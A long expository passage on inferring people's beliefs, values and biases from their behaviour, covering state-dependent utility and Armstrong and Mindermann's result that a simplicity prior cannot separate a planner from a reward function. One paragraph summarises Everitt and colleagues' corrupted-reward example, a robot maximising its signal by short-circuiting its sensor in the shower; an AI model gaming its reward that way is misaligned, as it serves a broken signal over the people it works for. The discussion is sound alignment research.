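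Whether others can accept this depends on what they want the probabilities for. In Tsakas's version of the example, a man is paralysed and may or may not recover. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If it is worth twice as much to her when he is well, she must think his chance is about 82%. Both accounts predict the same insurance choices, but they may give different predictions about whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

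Baccelli doubts that simplicity is a good reason to prefer the convention. Simplicity can justify an assumption that fits the data slightly less well than a complicated one, but here the rival accounts fit the choices equally well. Economists who study insurance also routinely let the value of money depend on a person's health.

Another option is to avoid separating beliefs from utilities. In her review of Wentworth's post, Kosoy argues that a machine should take over a person's prior probabilities together with the person's utility function, so that running the machine is rational by that person's own standards. It then wouldn't matter which of the equivalent pairs the machine had learned. New evidence multiplies the probability of each state by the same factor in both pairs, up to an overall constant, so the same acts remain best under both. This seems right, but the machine would then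 have to reason from the person's prior, however strange it is. It would also still have to tell the believer from the sceptic, since they respond differently to evidence.

### Attempts to separate beliefs from utilities

Economists have been looking for something better than Savage's convention since at least 1961, when Jacques Drèze suggested using cases where people can influence the event in question. What someone does to bring an event about is evidence of how much she wants it. But influence also makes her bets harder to interpret. Baccelli describes an archer who wins $100 if he misses the target. His eagerness to take the bet may show only that he intends to miss. The approach also doesn't work for Mr Smith, who can't affect the operation, or for questions that already have an answer, such as whether one's ancestors became ghosts.

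In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind instead considered what people would choose if they held different probabilities, stipulated by the observer. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that their method depends on an arbitrary choice of those probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Karni and Schmeidler had already found a more successful method in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (1980), which uses two kinds of preference. The observer first records Mr Smith's ordinary bets, then asks him to compare outcomes such as "$100 and the operation succeeded" and "$0 and the operation failed", and lotteries over them. Because the lotteries come with stated probabilities, his own opinion of his wife's chances doesn't affect his answers.

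For the version of Mr Smith who would enjoy money half as much if his wife died, the ordinary bets give money a weight of 50 if she lives and 25 if she dies. The hypothetical comparisons show that money is worth 100 to him if she lives and 50 if she dies. Dividing each weight by the matching value gives his real beliefs, a probability of 0.5 for each outcome. The method can't fully recover the beliefs of the devastated husband, but it can show that his choices are caused by indifference to money rather than certainty that she will live. A later generalisation, *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), likewise yields probabilities that are unique only within a subset of the states.

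But Mr Smith never faces the second kind of choice, because nobody can offer him his wife's certain survival with $100 or her certain death with nothing. Baccelli calls these "impossible choices", and argues that any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices whenever the person has no influence over the events. If he is right, an observer who only watches what people do cannot separate their beliefs from their values without an outside assumption.

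### Bets that nobody can settle

Everyone will eventually learn whether Mrs Smith survived, but many of the things people value can't be checked in this way. Wentworth notes in his review that we can't bet on something if we won't be able to tell what happened even in hindsight. A bet on a latent variable has to pay out on some observable sign of it, so the price someone will pay for the bet reveals their beliefs about the sign.

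Suppose the walker thinks her friend smiles 90% of the time when happy and 50% when not. If she also thinks there is an 80% chance that her friend is happy, she expects a smile with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. If she instead thinks the chance of happiness is 60%, but that her friend smiles out of politeness 70% of the time when unhappy, the probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7, which is also 0.82. Her bets on smiling can't distinguish the two cases, even if money is worth the same to her in both. Bets on several signs at once could narrow the possibilities, but only if the observer already knew something about how the signs relate to happiness in the walker's model.

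Appointing a judge to settle the bet doesn't help either, because the price someone will pay then depends on how she expects the judge to rule. Even a believer in ghosts will pay nothing for a bet that they exist if she is certain the judge will rule that they don't.

### What new information and speech can add

Observers have more than bets to go on. They can watch how people respond to news, and they can ask questions.

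In that example, one piece of news is enough to tell the believer from the sceptic and to work out each one's belief and value. The most that each was willing to pay for an offering rose by a factor of 4/(1 + 3p), where p is her original probability. The believer's limit rose from 1.5 to 2.4, a factor of 1.6, which gives p = 0.5. The sceptic's rose by a factor of about 3.5, which gives p = 0.05.

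The calculation relies on two assumptions, though. The first is that the observer knows how strong each person takes the evidence to be. Someone who began with a probability of 0.2 and a value of 7.5, and who thought the evidence about nine times more likely if the ghost exists, would behave just like the sceptic. Without this assumption, the observer can still put limits on the sceptic's value and probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so an offering must be worth at least 5.2 to her if the ghost exists, and her original probability must have been at most 1.5/5.2, or about 29%.

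The other assumption is that the cost of an offering matters equally whether or not there are ghosts. A third person could share the sceptic's probability of 0.05 and value of 30, but have a cost for the basic offering of 10 if ghosts exist and about 0.53 if they don't. She would behave exactly like the believer, both before and after any evidence whose strength they agree on. The algebra is the same as in Mr Smith's case, so observing how people respond to evidence can't replace an assumption about utility.

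Knowing how often a person expects to see the evidence would help tell the believer from her imitator. If the evidence turns up 80% of the time when ghosts exist and 20% of the time when they don't, the believer expects it half the time and her imitator only 23% of the time. Tsakas explains that a method Lu published in 2019 uses frequencies of this kind from large numbers of similar decisions, such as hiring or lending.

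Tsakas's own method is for one-off events. Suppose the paralysed man joins a drug trial that gives him a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise a placebo. His wife bets on which he received, with some bets counting only if he recovers and others only if he doesn't. Once she knows whether he is well, she presumably doesn't care which treatment he had, so the value of money no longer distorts her bets. Suppose she gives the drug a probability of 80% if he recovers and 40% if he doesn't. These average to the known 50% only if she thinks he has a 25% chance of recovery overall. The probability that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.5 probability of getting the placebo gives a 10% chance of recovery without the drug, which is what she believed before anyone mentioned the trial.

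The method assumes that she has no stake in the treatment itself, that the placebo changes nothing and that she accepts the 50% figure. Tsakas acknowledges that ordinary choices can't test any of these assumptions. But they are much easier to believe than the claim that money is worth the same to her whether or not her husband can move, so the method is an improvement. It doesn't obviously extend to latent variables, because bets that count only if ghosts exist can't be paid until someone establishes that they do.

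What people say can reveal more about their beliefs and values than their choices do. If the sceptic says she is almost sure there are no ghosts but couldn't bear to neglect her grandmother if she were wrong, an observer can tell her from the believer at once. The walker can say she cares about people she will never meet. Mr Smith can answer questions about choices he will never face, as Karni and Schmeidler's method requires.

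A perfectly rational person, however, treats talking as another action and says whatever has the highest expected utility. The sceptic might claim to be a believer to please her family. Experimenters often try to ensure honesty by paying people more for accurate probabilities, but Tsakas shows that these payments are also bets. If the wife thinks her husband has a 50% chance of recovery and money is worth twice as much to her when he is well, the usual payment rule will lead her to report 67%.

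Taking people at their word is still often sensible, and it rules out nearly all the strange combinations of belief and value that fit their behaviour. But it assumes that they are sincere and that their words match the beliefs they act on, and their choices can't confirm either assumption.

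## Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Mr Smith, the believer and the sceptic all chose well given their own beliefs and values, and the observer could assume this. Real people make mistakes, so an observer has to infer both a person's values and how those values turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this makes the ambiguity much worse. Without some assumption about how rational a person is, any values fit any behaviour, and they argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't fix this.

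Suppose a shop offers a woman a bar of chocolate for £2. She buys it if she has just seen a high number, such as a 90 on a poster, but declines if she has just seen a low one, such as a 10. The problem is to infer what she wants from this behaviour.

### Planners and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner represents the person's rationality and bias, and maps a reward function to a policy. A perfectly rational planner returns the best policy for any reward function. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π, and any such pair is a decomposition of π.

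The shopper's world has two states (she has just seen a high number or a low one) and two actions, so there are four possible policies. Hers is π(high) = buy and π(low) = decline. An observer can also include other parts of her history in the state, so the formalism covers people whose past affects their choices.

The observer in this setting knows π completely. He knows what the shopper would do after any number, at any price and in any shop, even if someone had manipulated her. This is deliberately more than any real observer knows. He can already predict everything she will do, so he has nothing left to learn from watching her. Moving her to a new environment doesn't help either, because he can treat it as more states of the same world, which π already covers.

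### Every reward function fits

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. So the shopper might hate chocolate, or care only about pleasing the shopkeeper, and still have a planner that makes her buy after high numbers.

Her behaviour rules out any planner that can't produce π, such as one that always declines, but it doesn't rule out any reward function. By definition, each remaining planner produces π when paired with at least one reward function.

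Suppose each of the four combinations of state and action has a reward of either −1 or 1, which makes 16 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4^16 planners, or about 4.3 billion. Learning π eliminates three-quarters of all pairs but leaves every reward function with the same number of compatible planners, 4^15. If the observer started out thinking that all pairs were equally probable, he still thinks all 16 reward functions are equally probable, even though he now knows everything about the shopper's behaviour.

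Armstrong and Mindermann make the same point with a formula. The probability of the policy given a reward function is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), where the sum runs over all planners p.

This has no defined value until the observer supplies P(p), a prior over planners, which can't come from observation. They see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

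### How this differs from the ambiguity of rational agents

Researchers already knew that even a perfectly rational agent's behaviour does not fully determine its reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a classification by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, who distinguish representational from experimental unidentifiability.

Representational ambiguity exists because the same preferences can be written with different numbers. Doubling all the shopper's rewards, or adding 5 to each of them, doesn't change which policy is best for her. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding potentials, the Φ terms described earlier, preserves the best policies in every Markov decision process.

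Experimental ambiguity comes from seeing the agent in too few situations. If chocolate always costs £2 and a rational shopper buys it, we learn only that it is worth at least £2 to her. Varying the price would reveal the exact value. Amin and Singh's general remedy is to observe the best policies in a class of environments that covers every way actions could have effects.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when an ambiguity matters. It treats a source of data as a function f that takes the true reward function and outputs what the learner sees. No amount of that data can distinguish reward functions that have the same output under f. It treats the intended use of the learned reward function as another function, g, which might output the best policy in some environment.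 The ambiguity is harmless if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), because reward functions that the data can't distinguish then serve the purpose equally well. For example, a learner who can't tell the shopper's rewards from the same rewards doubled will still buy her the right things.

When the planner is unknown, this test puts all reward functions in a single group, because every one of them is compatible with π. The group includes both the shopper's true reward function and its exact opposite, for which the best policy is the worst possible one by her true reward. Varying the price no longer helps. Suppose we find that she will pay up to £3.20 after a high number and up to £1.20 after a low one. We now know her policy in much more detail, but a planner that ignores its input can still produce that policy from any reward function.

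### What not knowing the reward can cost

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) contains a theorem that limits how well a machine can do by acting cautiously if it must do well whatever the shopper wants.

Suppose a machine decides each day for ten days whether to give the shopper chocolate. She may get 1 unit of reward for each day with chocolate and 0 for each day without, or the reverse. If the machine gives her chocolate on k days, its regret is 10 − k in the first case and k in the second. One of these must be at least 5, so no strategy can guarantee less than half the worst possible regret of 10.

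The general proof has the same structure. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the machine act for t steps. The reverse of a reward function R is 1 − R, so a strategy that earns a total of G under R earns t − G under the reverse. Choose the R with the largest gap between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. The strategy's regret under R is M − G. Under the reverse, the best possible total is t − m, so the regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible for any strategy, so at least one of them is at least half that amount.

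Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, in which a machine receives a reward signal that may be wrong. For example, a household robot might get the maximum signal by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor. If the signal could be wrong in any way, a true reward function with one kind of corruption produces the same signals as the reversed reward function with the corruption also reversed. The robot can't tell whether the signal overstates the value of standing in the shower or of baking cakes. Everitt and colleagues call this result a "no free lunch" theorem, a name for proofs that no method can do well without assumptions about the problem.

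Armstrong and Mindermann replace the corrupted signal with the person's policy, and the corruption with an unknown planner. A NeurIPS reviewer of their paper thought this step took little work and advised them to emphasise simplicity instead. That seems fair, though the step does show that human irrationality can do as much damage as a broken sensor.

The bound concerns the worst case, so we can't use it to judge how likely a large regret is. It is also the lowest worst-case regret that hedging can achieve. In the chocolate example, the machine can keep its regret to 5 by giving her chocolate on five days. A machine that picks one compatible reward function and optimises it can do twice as badly, because its regret is the full 10 if it gives her chocolate every day and she wanted none.

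### Three degenerate accounts of the shopper

A planner that ignores its input is a strange description of a person, and we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule it out. To check, we need the simplest compatible planner-reward pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three from the policy alone. These pairs are called degenerate because we can't learn anything useful from them about what the person wants.

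**A planner that ignores reward.** Let p_π be the planner that returns π for every reward function, and let the reward function be 0 everywhere. The pair (p_π, 0) describes a shopper who has no preferences but still follows π.

**A greedy planner, rewarded for following the policy.** The greedy planner p_g always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Let R_π(s, a) be 1 if π(s) = a and 0 otherwise. The shopper then gets 1 for buying after a high number, 1 for declining after a low number, and 0 for doing anything else. Given this reward, p_g returns π. Although it never looks ahead, it makes no mistakes, because following π earns the maximum reward at every step. On this account, the shopper is perfectly rational and everything she does is what she wants to do.

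The **double negative** reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, −p is the planner that treats every reward function as if it had the opposite sign, so −p(R) = p(−R). This means −p_g always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. It is paired with −R_π, which gives −1 for each thing the shopper actually does and 0 for the alternative. After a high number, buying scores −1 and declining scores 0, so −p_g buys. After a low number, the scores are swapped, so it declines. Under this pair, the shopper always chooses the option she wants least, and gets −1 each time when she could have had 0.

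All three accounts predict her behaviour without error, but each implies something different about how to help her. If she wants nothing, it doesn't matter what a machine does. If she wants whatever she does, the machine should copy her, including any mistakes. If the double negative is right, the machine should buy her chocolate only after low numbers.

### A bias or a taste?

Most people would instead say that the shopper has an anchoring bias, a tendency for an irrelevant number to pull someone's estimate towards it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on this bias by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. As *Three anchorings* describes it, the experimenter asks people to think of the last two digits of their social security number, then asks whether they would pay that amount for some chocolates, and finally what they would actually pay. The digits are effectively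 random and unrelated to chocolate, but they influenced the prices people named. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Each person has only one social security number, so the experiment compares different people, whereas we know how the one shopper responds to both numbers.

Suppose a bar is really worth £2.20 to the shopper, and a high number raises the most she will pay by £1 while a low number lowers it by £1. This gives the observed limits of £3.20 and £1.20. At a price of £2, she is right to buy after a high number and wrong to decline after a low one. But the limits would be the same if the bar were worth only £1.80 to her, a high number added £1.40 and a low number took away 60p. Her mistake would then be to buy after the high number. So even an observer who is sure she has an anchoring bias can't tell from her policy which of her two choices is the error.

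It is also possible that she has no bias and just enjoys chocolate more after seeing high numbers. A bar is then worth £3.20 to her after a high number and £1.20 after a low one, and she makes no mistakes at all. The table compares all six accounts at a price of £2, counting the value of declining as 0. (The units for the degenerate pairs are arbitrary.)

| Account of the shopper | Value of buying after a high number | Value of buying after a low number | When a machine should buy her chocolate |
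|---|---|---|---|
| Planner ignores reward | 0 | 0 | It makes no difference |
| Greedy planner, rewarded for following π | +1 | −1 | After high numbers |
| Double negative | −1 | +1 | After low numbers |
| Anchoring bias, bar worth £2.20 | +£0.20 | +£0.20 | Always |
| Anchoring bias, bar worth £1.80 | −£0.20 | −£0.20 | Never |
| Taste for chocolate after high numbers | +£1.20 | −£0.80 | After high numbers |

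The taste account seems absurd only because of what we already believe about people. *Three anchorings* compares the experiment with two thought experiments. In one, the seller is either polite or very rude. In the other, the chocolates are either delicious or disgusting. The post predicts that people would pay less to the rude seller and less for the disgusting chocolates. Almost everyone would call the effect of the digits a bias and the effect of flavour a preference, and people would probably disagree about rudeness. Yet the behaviour has the same form in all three cases, since one detail changes and the price changes with it.

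Armstrong (2021), in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, counts six combinations of bias and preference that all lead to the same bids in an auction. He imagines someone bidding for chocolate where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a rational bidder has reason to bid exactly what the chocolate is worth to him. The announcer first mentions a random number, which pulls the bid up or down. The bidder may have an anchoring bias, or he may enjoy naming prices close to numbers he has just heard. The announcer also describes milk chocolate as "sweet" and dark chocolate as "sour". A bidder who prefers dark chocolate, but whose bids respond to the pleasantness of the words, can bid exactly like one who prefers milk chocolate and ignores the words. Or the words may actually change how much he enjoys the chocolate.

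We could try to distinguish these explanations by letting the bidder choose the number himself. If he enjoys bidding close to the number, he should choose a low one, so that he can enjoy this and still bid less. If he has an anchoring bias and knows it, he should choose the amount he would have bid without an anchor. Armstrong accepts that the two bidders would behave differently, but even if the bidder chooses that unanchored amount, an observer can still call him fully rational by adding another reward, for naming numbers close to his real valuation when asked to choose one. We find this contrived because we already assume that people want money and would rather not be swayed by irrelevant numbers. Armstrong thinks these assumptions are true, but says that a machine won't learn them just by observing people.

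### Why the degenerate pairs are simple

No-free-lunch results usually no longer apply once we adopt a simplicity prior. If every possible continuation of a sequence is equally probable, then a million alternating zeros and ones tell us nothing about the next digit, but if shorter programs are more probable, we should expect the pattern to continue. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem for planners and rewards. The complexity of a pair, K(p, R), is the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

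Any compatible pair must contain at least as much information as the policy, apart from a few bits, because applying p to R gives π. A degenerate pair adds only a few lines to a program for π, turning it into either a planner that always returns π or a reward function that checks whether an action matches π. So a degenerate pair can't be much longer than the shortest compatible pair.

To make "a few more lines" precise, Armstrong and Mindermann list six basic operations:

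- apply a planner to a reward function, which gives a policy
- turn a policy π into the planner p_π, which always returns it
- turn a policy π into the reward function R_π, which rewards following it
- pair a planner with the zero reward function
- pair a reward function with the greedy planner
- negate both members of a pair

Chains of these operations turn any compatible pair into each of the degenerate pairs. For example, from (p, R), we apply p to R to get π, turn π into p_π and attach the zero reward function, which gives (p_π, 0). A programming language is "c-reasonable" if applying any of the three chains to a pair, or negating it, lengthens the pair's shortest description by at most c bits. The language is simply "reasonable" if c seems acceptably small.

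For the proof, suppose the simplest pair compatible with π needs K_min bits. The chain just described turns this pair into (p_π, 0) and adds at most c bits, so K(p_π, 0) ≤ K_min + c. The other two chains give the same bound for (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π). If the simplest pair for the shopper takes a million bits and c is 100, each of the three degenerate pairs takes at most 1,000,100 bits.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Penalising programs that take a long time to run seems to count against the greedy planner, which must recompute the whole policy for each action it evaluates. An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how to avoid this recomputation if the planner can read the program for its reward function. The planner checks whether that program is just a wrapper around a policy and, if so, runs the policy once. The planner that ignores reward is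 already fast. Another suggestion is to require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But one can then split the states into two sets by a simple rule and use a different degenerate pair on each. For example, the shopper might be indifferent after high numbers and perfectly rational after low ones.

Machine learning systems penalise complicated models through various forms of regularisation, not by computing Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's earlier post on the same argument, cautioned that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to these methods. He still took the proof as suggestive evidence that they would fail too.

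### The same values with the sign reversed

The operation that negates both members of a pair causes a further problem, which has nothing to do with the degenerate pairs. Let (p, R) be the intended decomposition, a sensible account of the shopper's values and biases. Then

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π,

so (−p, −R) is also compatible with her policy. In a c-reasonable language, negating a pair adds at most c bits. Negating it again restores the original, so going back also adds at most c bits. The complexities of (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore differ by at most c.

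This matters because −R keeps all the detail of the true reward function. A machine that learned −R would have precise information about what the shopper cares about, but in maximising −R it would try to give her the opposite.

Opposite values can lead to the same act in ordinary life too. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, and Alice holds two more kings, so Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand. Two reward functions, each exactly the negative of the other in this hand, could explain her call. She may want to win the money, and judge from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confident play that he does have them.

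If Alice were a real person, we would settle the matter by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows what Bob is holding. (Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we already rely on many assumptions about people when we do this.) But watching more hands cannot rule out the negated pair, because it matches her behaviour in every situation by construction.

A simplicity prior may favour one sign over the other, but there is no obvious reason why it should favour the right one. The theorem doesn't exclude a strong preference, because it only limits the difference in complexity to c. If negation adds 20 bits, a prior proportional to 2^(−K) makes the pair without the extra minus signs about a million times more probable than the other. But it isn't clear which pair that is. A program that picks the action with the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest, and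 a list of what the shopper dislikes may be about as short as a list of what she likes. If the shortest account of her happens to use penalties and a planner that minimises them, a machine that reads the penalties as rewards will get her preferences backwards.

### How much depends on the language

All of these results hold for c-reasonable languages, but they are weak if c is large. In a language rigged to favour the intended pair, like the one described earlier, converting that pair to (p_π, 0) would add a huge number of bits, so the language would be c-reasonable only for a huge c. The theorem would still be true, but the degenerate pairs could be far more complex than the intended one.

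For ordinary programming languages, I don't think this definition of "reasonable" is chosen just to make the theorem true, though it might look that way.

The designers of these languages weren't thinking about human values, and in nearly all of the languages, a minus sign or a loop that finds the highest score takes only a few characters. So for these languages, c is probably small compared with the length of any program that predicts everything a person would do.

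The constant c may still be large enough to matter. Under a simplicity prior, a pair that is 100 bits longer than another starts out 2^100 times less probable, so a degenerate pair can be within 100 bits of the simplest and still be unlikely to be chosen. The same NeurIPS reviewer objected that the constant could be large and that the submitted draft gave no upper bound on it. The number of pairs that count as among the simplest grows exponentially with the constant, so a large one would make the result unimpressive. The reviewer nevertheless expected the central claim to hold. The published version builds the constant into the definition of a reasonable language but doesn't calculate c for any actual language.

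The theorem therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but not that they are shorter than the intended pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue separately that the intended pair is longer, but they don't claim to prove it.

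## Is the intended split more complex than the simplest one?

The degenerate pairs are provably close to the minimum length, but the intended pair could be shorter still, and a simplicity prior could then find it. An early draft of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017), claimed to show that the simplest explanations of behaviour are generally degenerate. The published version only conjectures (Conjecture 9) that, in any reasonable language, a reasonable pair is not close to the simplest pair compatible with a human policy. A "reasonable" pair here is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann can't define this more exactly, because an exact definition would probably solve the problem, so their case for the conjecture is mostly informal.

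Daniel Kokotajlo challenged the conjecture in 2019 and argued about it at length with Armstrong and Shah. His rival hypothesis is that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy. The proof doesn't contradict this. A degenerate pair is a wrapper around a program for the policy, and the shortest such program may work by applying the intended planner to the intended reward function. If the intended pair takes 1,000,000 bits and the wrapper takes 50, the degenerate pair takes 1,000,050, and a search that starts with the shortest pairs will reach the intended pair before the degenerate one. Kokotajlo doesn't believe his hypothesis, but he thinks the reasons for rejecting it are weak.

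### How much a judgement of bias contains

One reason Armstrong and Mindermann give is that any sensible account of a person's biases must be very detailed. For a shopper with an anchoring bias, the account must give the size of the bias for every product and every number she might see, and for her specifically, not just the average customer. Any planner-reward pair also determines her regret in each state. For the intended pair, her regret varies in complicated ways from state to state, but for each degenerate pair it is the same at every step.

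People make these judgements so easily that they seem simple. Armstrong and Mindermann compare them to social skills and cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that what people find effortless is often very hard to program. Armstrong later added that the split is simple for anyone who already has a human theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and wishes to others. People can't switch this ability off to see how complicated the task is without it.

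Kokotajlo accepts all of this but thinks the argument is incomplete. A human policy comes from an enormous neural network operating in a varied world, so every program that reproduces it will be long. The conjecture holds only if some other pair is shorter than the intended one, and the detail in the intended pair doesn't show that.

### Information beyond the policy

Armstrong and Mindermann next claim that even someone who knows the whole policy must make many further choices to reach a particular split, and that people make those choices differently. Joan Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People within one culture also disagree about what is rational, for example over a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

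In the first choice, you can have $1 million for certain, or a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million implies that 0.11 × u($1m) is greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and taking the 10% chance implies the opposite, so no utility function fits both. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about what was rational here, and that some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one of the answers. The order of survey questions can also change the values people report. A split of the shopper's policy therefore contains information about whoever made it. Asking her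 to make it herself doesn't avoid this, because her answer may depend on how and when we ask.

Kokotajlo replies that a pair can contain more information than the policy without being more complex. His example is a long row of nines, which we can write out or describe in a phrase. The phrase is shorter, though it also contains information about how to spell "digits", which the row doesn't.

Armstrong answered with an analogy about compressed files. If one file unpacks into a picture, and another unpacks into the same picture plus an unrelated one, the second file must be larger. The shared picture stands for the policy, and the extra one for a full record of the person's biases. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* shortens this to the claim that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy. One reader of that post doubted it, since much of behaviour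 has nothing to do with beliefs or preferences. But a compatible pair has to reproduce those irrelevant details too, so the planner must contain them.

A standard result about Kolmogorov complexity shows where the disagreement lies. Let b be the record of biases and π\* the shortest program for the policy π. Then, apart from a small constant,

K(π, b) = K(π) + K(b | π\*),

where the last term is the number of extra bits needed to produce b for someone who already has π\*. Armstrong's second picture is unrelated to the first, which makes this term large. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the term is small, because π\* contains the intended planner and reward function and a short routine can work out the biases from them. Kokotajlo therefore objected that the analogy assumes what it is supposed to prove. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple route from the policy to the biases, but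 said that anyone who claims there is one needs to support the claim.

The draft submitted to NeurIPS assumed outright that this term was large. It required that describing the policy and the biases together take over 5C more bits than describing the policy alone, where C is a constant that covers the complexity of the basic operations. The reviewer who worried about the size of C also called this a strong, unjustified assumption and thought the 5 looked chosen to make the proof work. The reviewer found the explanation in Armstrong and Mindermann's written response convincing and raised the paper's score.

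Kokotajlo's reply doesn't fully deal with the disagreement between judges. If two cultures split the same policy differently and both splits are reasonable, they can't both be the simplest unless they tie. He could say that one culture is mistaken, but Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable split by human judgement, and the humans disagree. On the other hand, the disagreement may not add many bits, since picking one split from a list of 1,000 takes only 10.

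### Why nobody has found a recipe

Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that turns behaviour into values and biases. Philosophers have suggested reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and particular judgements until they agree, but nobody has specified it precisely enough to settle disputes. Economists' theory of revealed preference assumes that people choose what they want. This often works well, but someone who fails at an achievable goal didn't necessarily want to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this record as a sign that the task is difficult, not as a proof.

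Kokotajlo responds that physicists haven't finished their work either, and they too rely on hunches and rules of thumb instead of testing every possible theory in order of length. Few people conclude from this that the simplest theory that fits all the data would be wrong.

The long search is weak evidence for another reason. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, there is a simple recipe: find the shortest program for the policy and read off its two parts. Someone who knew that this program was a million bits long, a fact that takes about 20 bits to write down, could in principle find it by running all programs of that length side by side until one produced the policy. There are 2^1,000,000 of them, so nobody will ever do this. Kolmogorov complexity measures only the length of the recipe, not the computation needed to follow it. Philosophers and economists have been looking for a recipe they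 could follow, so they might well have failed even if the short one exists.

### The comparison with physics

Kokotajlo objects more broadly that the argument would also defeat Occam's razor in physics. Let C be the initial conditions of the universe, L its laws and E everything that ever happens. Then L(C) = E, just as p(R) = π. In one degenerate pair, C is empty and L is a law that E happens. In another, C is E itself and the laws do nothing. Both pairs can specify E using the true laws and initial conditions instead of listing every event, so they are only slightly longer than the simplest pair.

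The reasons for Conjecture 9 also have parallels in physics. The true laws are complicated, they settle questions that the history of events leaves open, and physicists are still looking for them. Kokotajlo argues that if none of this counts against Occam's razor in physics, it shouldn't count against using the razor to infer human values.

Relying on a degenerate pair in physics would do real damage. Kokotajlo imagines asking what would have happened if someone had posted the nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the law is that E happens whatever the initial conditions, changing those conditions changes nothing, so posting the codes would seem perfectly safe.

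Armstrong replied that a physicist with unlimited data and computing power would have nothing left to do after solving prediction, whereas an observer who can predict everything the shopper does still has to work out what she wants. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* he imagines a theory on which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. This theory starts out less probable than general relativity because it is more complicated, and no observation can change the odds between the two. That does no harm in physics, because both theories give the same predictions. But two accounts of the shopper that predict the same behaviour can lead a machine to do opposite things for her. In physics, the choice of theory would matter only to someone whose values involved the angels, because she would act differently depending on whether she believed in them,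 and only her prior could decide that.

The launch codes do show that physicists want more than predictions of what will actually happen, but another participant in the discussion noticed a difference between the two cases that seems to matter more. Laws turn events into later events, so a single history contains many visible examples of the same laws acting on different inputs. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and we see only one policy and never see the reward function.

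The two cases differ even more than this, because π already covers what the shopper would do in situations that never arise. The equivalent in physics would be a record of what would follow from every possible starting point. That record would rule out the law that E always happens, and we could look up the answer to the question about the launch codes in it. The complete policy, by contrast, is still compatible with every reward function.

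Kokotajlo made a similar objection to the sign flip. We can give any theory a twin by inverting some part of it and then inverting it back, so if simplicity can't distinguish R from −R, it presumably can't distinguish any theory from its twin. Armstrong answered that Occam's razor works in other fields, which suggests that values are a special case. The angels help to explain why, since choosing the wrong twin of a physical theory doesn't change its predictions, but a machine that chooses −R over R will act on −R.

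### What ten bits are worth

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that complexity "fails to distinguish" a reasonable reward function from its negative. This follows from their definition of "comparable complexity", which allows the lengths of two pairs to differ by up to c bits. But a simplicity prior may still strongly favour one pair over the other. If the extra minus signs add 10 bits, the flipped pair starts out 1,024 times less probable than the intended pair.

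A machine that maximised expected reward wouldn't even need such good odds. Suppose it gives R a probability of q and −R a probability of 1 − q. The expected reward of any outcome is then

q × R + (1 − q) × (−R) = (2q − 1) × R.

2q − 1 is about 0.998 when the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of R, and 1/3 when they are 2 to 1. In both cases the machine ranks outcomes as R does, so a one-bit advantage is enough. But if that one bit favours −R, 2q − 1 is negative and the machine ranks all outcomes in reverse.

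Which pair is shorter depends on the programming language. The intended pair may be 10 bits shorter in a language with a built-in command for finding the highest score, and the flipped pair may be 10 bits shorter in a language designed for minimisation. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour doesn't change the relative odds set by the choice of language.

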